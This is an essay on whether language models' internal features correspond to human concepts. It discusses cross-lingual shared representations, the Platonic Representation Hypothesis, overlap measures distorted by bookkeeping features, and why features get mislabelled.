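This is good evidence that Haiku's representations are more abstract than the words of any one language, but weaker evidence that they are human. Counting characters is as useful in French text as in English, so a model's character count might also be shared across languages without being any more like a thought. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared representations form even when no language dominates the training data, and attributes them to the architecture. If so, they may reflect how transformers work more than how people think.

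Grammar falls between counting and word meaning. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) describes features for number, gender and tense that Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B use across many languages. Deleting only the shared features reduced classifiers for these properties to near-chance accuracy in every language. The paper calls the properties "concepts", but a tense feature, like one for clause structure, may have a human counterpart that isn't a concept in the narrow sense.

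### Do different models converge?

Another argument starts from similarities between models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and the paper compares text and pictures to those shadows.

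Their main measure compares nearest neighbours in two models. For a photograph and its caption, it takes the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to that caption, and the ten photographs that a vision model represents as most similar to that photograph. If three of the captions belong to three of the photographs, the pair scores 0.3. The alignment between the two models is the average score over many pairs.

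Better language models were more closely aligned with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. If the score compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, fewer than two would be shared on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why different models may come to represent the world in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best ones, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The paper also suggests that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

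Character counts don't fit this account well. They depend on how someone laid out a text, which a photograph of the scene it describes can't show, yet language models from several companies represent them along similar curves. Language models can therefore agree because they all have to predict text, without resembling people.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also questioned how much convergence there is by challenging the original measurements. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they compared similarity scores with the scores that shuffled data would produce by chance. Measures of overall similarity then largely stopped rising with model size, but measures of whether models place the same items close together kept rising. The distances between items did not become more alike.

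Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best score across many layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity. They consider overall convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but notes that researchers don't agree on what models are converging towards.

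A similarity score also doesn't show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis needs a way to determine this, and recommends studying what representations do within the whole system. The line-breaking study did so for the character count by overwriting the count and checking whether the line break changed. By that standard, we know more about what the count represents than about what most features in a similarity score represent.

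### Human concepts in models, and model concepts in humans

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models directly with people in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. After 24 examples, LLaMA3-70B answered correctly 89% of the time. Predictions from its internal states of how similar people would find pairs of concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings, compared with 0.46 for an older method. The researchers also used the model's states to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. These predictions were right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

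The result from Xu and colleagues is much better evidence of human-like concepts than shared features or alignment with vision models. But they started with things people have words for, mostly objects. A test like this can show that a model has human concepts, but it can't find concepts that only the model has.

If *H* is the set of human concepts and *M* is the set of the model's concepts, there are two different overlaps:

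- the share of human concepts that the model has, |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*H*|
- the share of the model's concepts that humans have, |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*M*|

A model that had every human concept and thousands of others would score 100% on the first measure and much lower on the second. The claim that a model thinks *in* human terms is presumably about the second measure, which is also the one that depends on whether *M* includes bookkeeping variables.

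Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, use the same two sets to argue that human words aren't enough for understanding AI. They assume that people and machines have different concepts. Their best example is the chess program AlphaZero. Other researchers extracted strategies from it that were new to people and taught these strategies to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and his coauthors expect such differences to grow as machines outperform people in more areas, so they reject the idea that larger models will automatically come to share our concepts.

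Hewitt and colleagues also think apparent matches can mislead us. Researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the neuron's concept a new name, such as "sentiment" with a small *M* for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept. They suggest that people look for human-like things in models and are too easily satisfied when they find something close.

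### What a state represents and how it is encoded

A character count is a poor example of a concept that people have no words for, because "characters left on this line" is an ordinary English phrase. The rippling curve in several dimensions that encodes the quantity is much harder to describe.

But we can't describe the encoding of human concepts in everyday English either. Someone who thinks about a bridge doesn't know what pattern of activity in her brain represents it. If an unfamiliar encoding made a model's concept alien, her own concept of a bridge would be alien to her. A fair comparison would set the model's curve beside activity in the brain. Models and people both distinguish small quantities more finely than large ones, so at least one similarity is already known.

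Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long description can explain any concept, but argue that we need short words to use concepts conveniently and combine them. This argument suits Llama's countdown better than Haiku's character count, because Llama's common unit of length may not correspond exactly to words or characters. "Nearly finished" partly describes the countdown, but a new word might be more precise.

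Hewitt and colleagues tried teaching models new words, including one for length. They replaced "ensure" with an invented word in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". They then trained only the vector for that word, leaving the rest of Google's Gemma model unchanged. In their test, Gemma never met the length requirements when the instructions used "ensure", but it met them much more often with the new word.

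The unchanged part of the network could evidently produce longer answers, even though the usual instruction didn't make it. But the new word may only mean "write more". One could test this by using the word with a limit that never appeared in training, such as 50 words. If Gemma then wrote a short answer, the word would have combined with a new number, which is closer to what Evans required of a concept.

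Another of their invented words did work in a new combination. They trained it on answers that Gemma had rated highly, so it meant roughly "good by Gemma's standards". Training never included the negative, but asking for an answer that was "extremely not" good in this sense lowered Gemma's average rating from 3.8 to 3.2 out of 5. A concept can apparently come from a model's own judgments and still combine with ordinary words, though no one has tried this with a character count.

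### How bookkeeping changes the score

Suppose a researcher finds 1,000 features in a model, of which 700 match human concepts and 300 are bookkeeping. Suppose also that 100 of the bookkeeping features have a counterpart in unconscious human processing.

| What she compares | Matches | Features included | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features with human concepts | 700 | 1,000 | 70% |
| All except bookkeeping with human concepts | 700 | 700 | 100% |
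| All features with human concepts and unconscious processing | 800 | 1,000 | 80% |

Every row describes the same model, yet someone who reads only the percentages could conclude that nearly a third of its concepts are alien or that none are, depending on the row. Millière and Buckner trace many disputes about language models to unstated assumptions that determine which evidence researchers consider relevant, and here the assumption is about what to count as a concept.

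The 70% figure also depends on what counts as a match. People have a concept of line length, so if representing the same thing were enough, the character count would match a human concept. The example treats it as unmatched because it seems to do a different job from the human concept. A researcher who matched features by content alone would count some of the 300 bookkeeping features as matches, which would raise the figure.

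Calling everything unfamiliar in a model "machinery" would make the claim that models think in human terms impossible to test. The score would be 100% whatever the model contained, so a high score would not be evidence for the claim. Even AlphaZero's new strategies would be left out of the comparison, because one could dismiss them as part of the way it calculates moves.

The opposite mistake is to count every internal state of a model as a concept, then call the ones that don't match human concepts alien. Human brains also have states that aren't normally among a person's concepts, such as those representing the mismatch between the two eyes' images or the distance to the next word. By this test, a brain with 700 concepts and 300 such states would also score 70%, and we would have to say that people don't think entirely in human terms.

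### One criterion for both sides

Both mistakes come from treating models and people differently. The obvious remedy is to choose one criterion and apply it to both.

Under the broad criterion, anything that a system represents and uses would count as a concept. The model's concepts would include its representation of Paris and its estimate of the characters remaining. Human concepts would also include Paris, along with a writer's sense of the space left on a card and the distances that guide eye movements. The writer's sense of space is a plausible match for the model's estimate. An exact token position probably has no human match, and the difference between the images in a person's two eyes has no match in a model that only reads text. The claim that models think in human terms could therefore turn out to be false, which is an advantage of the broad criterion.

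The narrow criterion would include only representations that recombine freely. It would exclude the distances that guide eye movements, and also the character count unless it passed the test. The familiar features would have to pass too. Bookkeeping features could still lower the overlap with human concepts, but only if they recombined freely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 400 of the 700 familiar features and 50 of the 300 bookkeeping features do. If people have matching concepts for all 400 but for only 10 of the 50, the overlap is 410 out of 450, or 91%.

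The proposal has practical problems. Researchers can overwrite a state inside a model, but they mostly have to infer what people represent from behaviour, reports and brain activity. Psychologists may also have missed some unconscious processes that resemble something in a model. The 80% in the example would then be too low, and new discoveries in psychology could raise it without any change to the model.

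Almost anything or almost nothing in a model can match a human concept, depending on how precisely it is described. A sense of how full the line is has a clear human counterpart, but the same variable described as "characters since the last line break, estimated from the number of tokens" has none. It would help to settle the level of description before looking for matches. Since even two people's concepts of a bridge aren't identical, it would also help to demand no closer a match between a model and a person than between two people.

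Finally, features may be the wrong things to count. Haiku has ten features for a single quantity, the character count. If the 300 bookkeeping features in the example also represented one quantity per ten features, and the other 700 each represented a different one, there would be 730 variables. The lowest score would then rise from 70% to 96%.

These problems make any single percentage hard to trust, but they aren't a reason to use different criteria for models and people. A researcher would do better to report a broad score and a narrow score, and to list what she included in each.

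### How features get misleading names

All these scores assume that someone has correctly worked out what each feature represents. Bookkeeping features are easy to mislabel. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at text that activates it strongly, and often have a language model suggest the name. But someone looking at a highlighted word can easily miss that it is about 60 characters into the line.

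Sinii and Balagansky looked for position features in open models and found one in Llama-3.1-8B that was most active about 62 characters after a line break. Others peaked at different points across almost the whole line. Automatic descriptions of these features often sounded plausible but left out that they track position.

Gurnee and colleagues had similar trouble even though they didn't rely on automatic names. They saw dozens of features that seemed to be vaguely about newlines and text with line breaks, and couldn't tell from the examples how the features differed. The differences became clear only when they tested the features on artificial text with line widths they controlled.

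Mistakes like these can make a model look more human. A line break is familiar to people, so a position counter labeled "newline" would probably count as a match. If 60 of the 300 bookkeeping features in the example were mislabeled this way, the score would rise from 70% to 76%.

Some naming methods leave out bookkeeping by design. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini sort the features behind a model's answer into named groups. It found the unstated middle step in 97 of 100 cases for questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. But they instructed it to leave out grammatical and structural patterns, including capitalisation, and gave it the rule "Concept = valid group. Sentence structure = Ungrouped."

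This makes sense for their purpose of producing a readable diagram of how the model reached its answer. The instructions also ask for everyday vocabulary and names of at most five words. If someone used the groups to measure how human the model's concepts were, the score would be very high, but much of it would come from the instructions. Patel and colleagues also found the names too coarse to capture the known steps of arithmetic.

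Methods that translate activations into words, such as the J-lens, have a similar bias, because they output human words whatever the network is doing. A readable list of words doesn't show that the model's processing as a whole is in human terms. We also can't assume that everything outside J-space is alien, since most of an ordinary concept's representation lies there.

Published examples are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their case studies from these successes. The remaining prompts may involve equally familiar concepts that the method can't untangle, or they may involve most of the unfamiliar ones.

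### Computation without nameable features

Some parts of a model's processing may not be covered by any list of features, however well the features are named. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepts that networks represent many things as directions in their activations. The essay questions the stronger claim that nearly everything a network uses is such a direction, with a single meaning that people can understand on its own.

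One of its examples is a bookkeeping variable. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter to stop at the right point, but the counter may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a counter like this, you would probably learn very little from the texts that activated it until you understood the procedure.

The character count is an easier case because line length is a property of the text, so researchers could vary it and watch how the features responded. Their success gives some reason to think that people can name bookkeeping variables that track the text, but much less reason to think they could name ones that track the network's own internal steps.

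The essay also describes how a list of features could grow without improving understanding. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A tool that looks for too many features might report nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". All nine names would be familiar, but the list would not show that the network combines colours with shapes. This would be a particular problem for anyone testing whether the network's representations meet the generality constraint.

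Some knowledge may not have its own representation. The essay borrows Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can behave as if it follows a rule without storing the rule anywhere. When AlphaZero prefers one move to another after searching through many possible continuations, the preference comes from the whole search, and there may be no internal state that represents why the move is better.

Something similar may happen when a small transformer closes a bracket by attending to the matching opening one, since much of its ability lies in where it attends. In Lindsey and colleagues' work on opposites, one important link in the French example, between the features for opposites and those for largeness, ran through changes in attention, which their method couldn't trace.

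An overlap score for features also doesn't measure the steps that connect them, so a model could score 100% for human concepts and still use them in ways that no person would. The features that Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 all have simple English descriptions, but few people would add the numbers the way it does.
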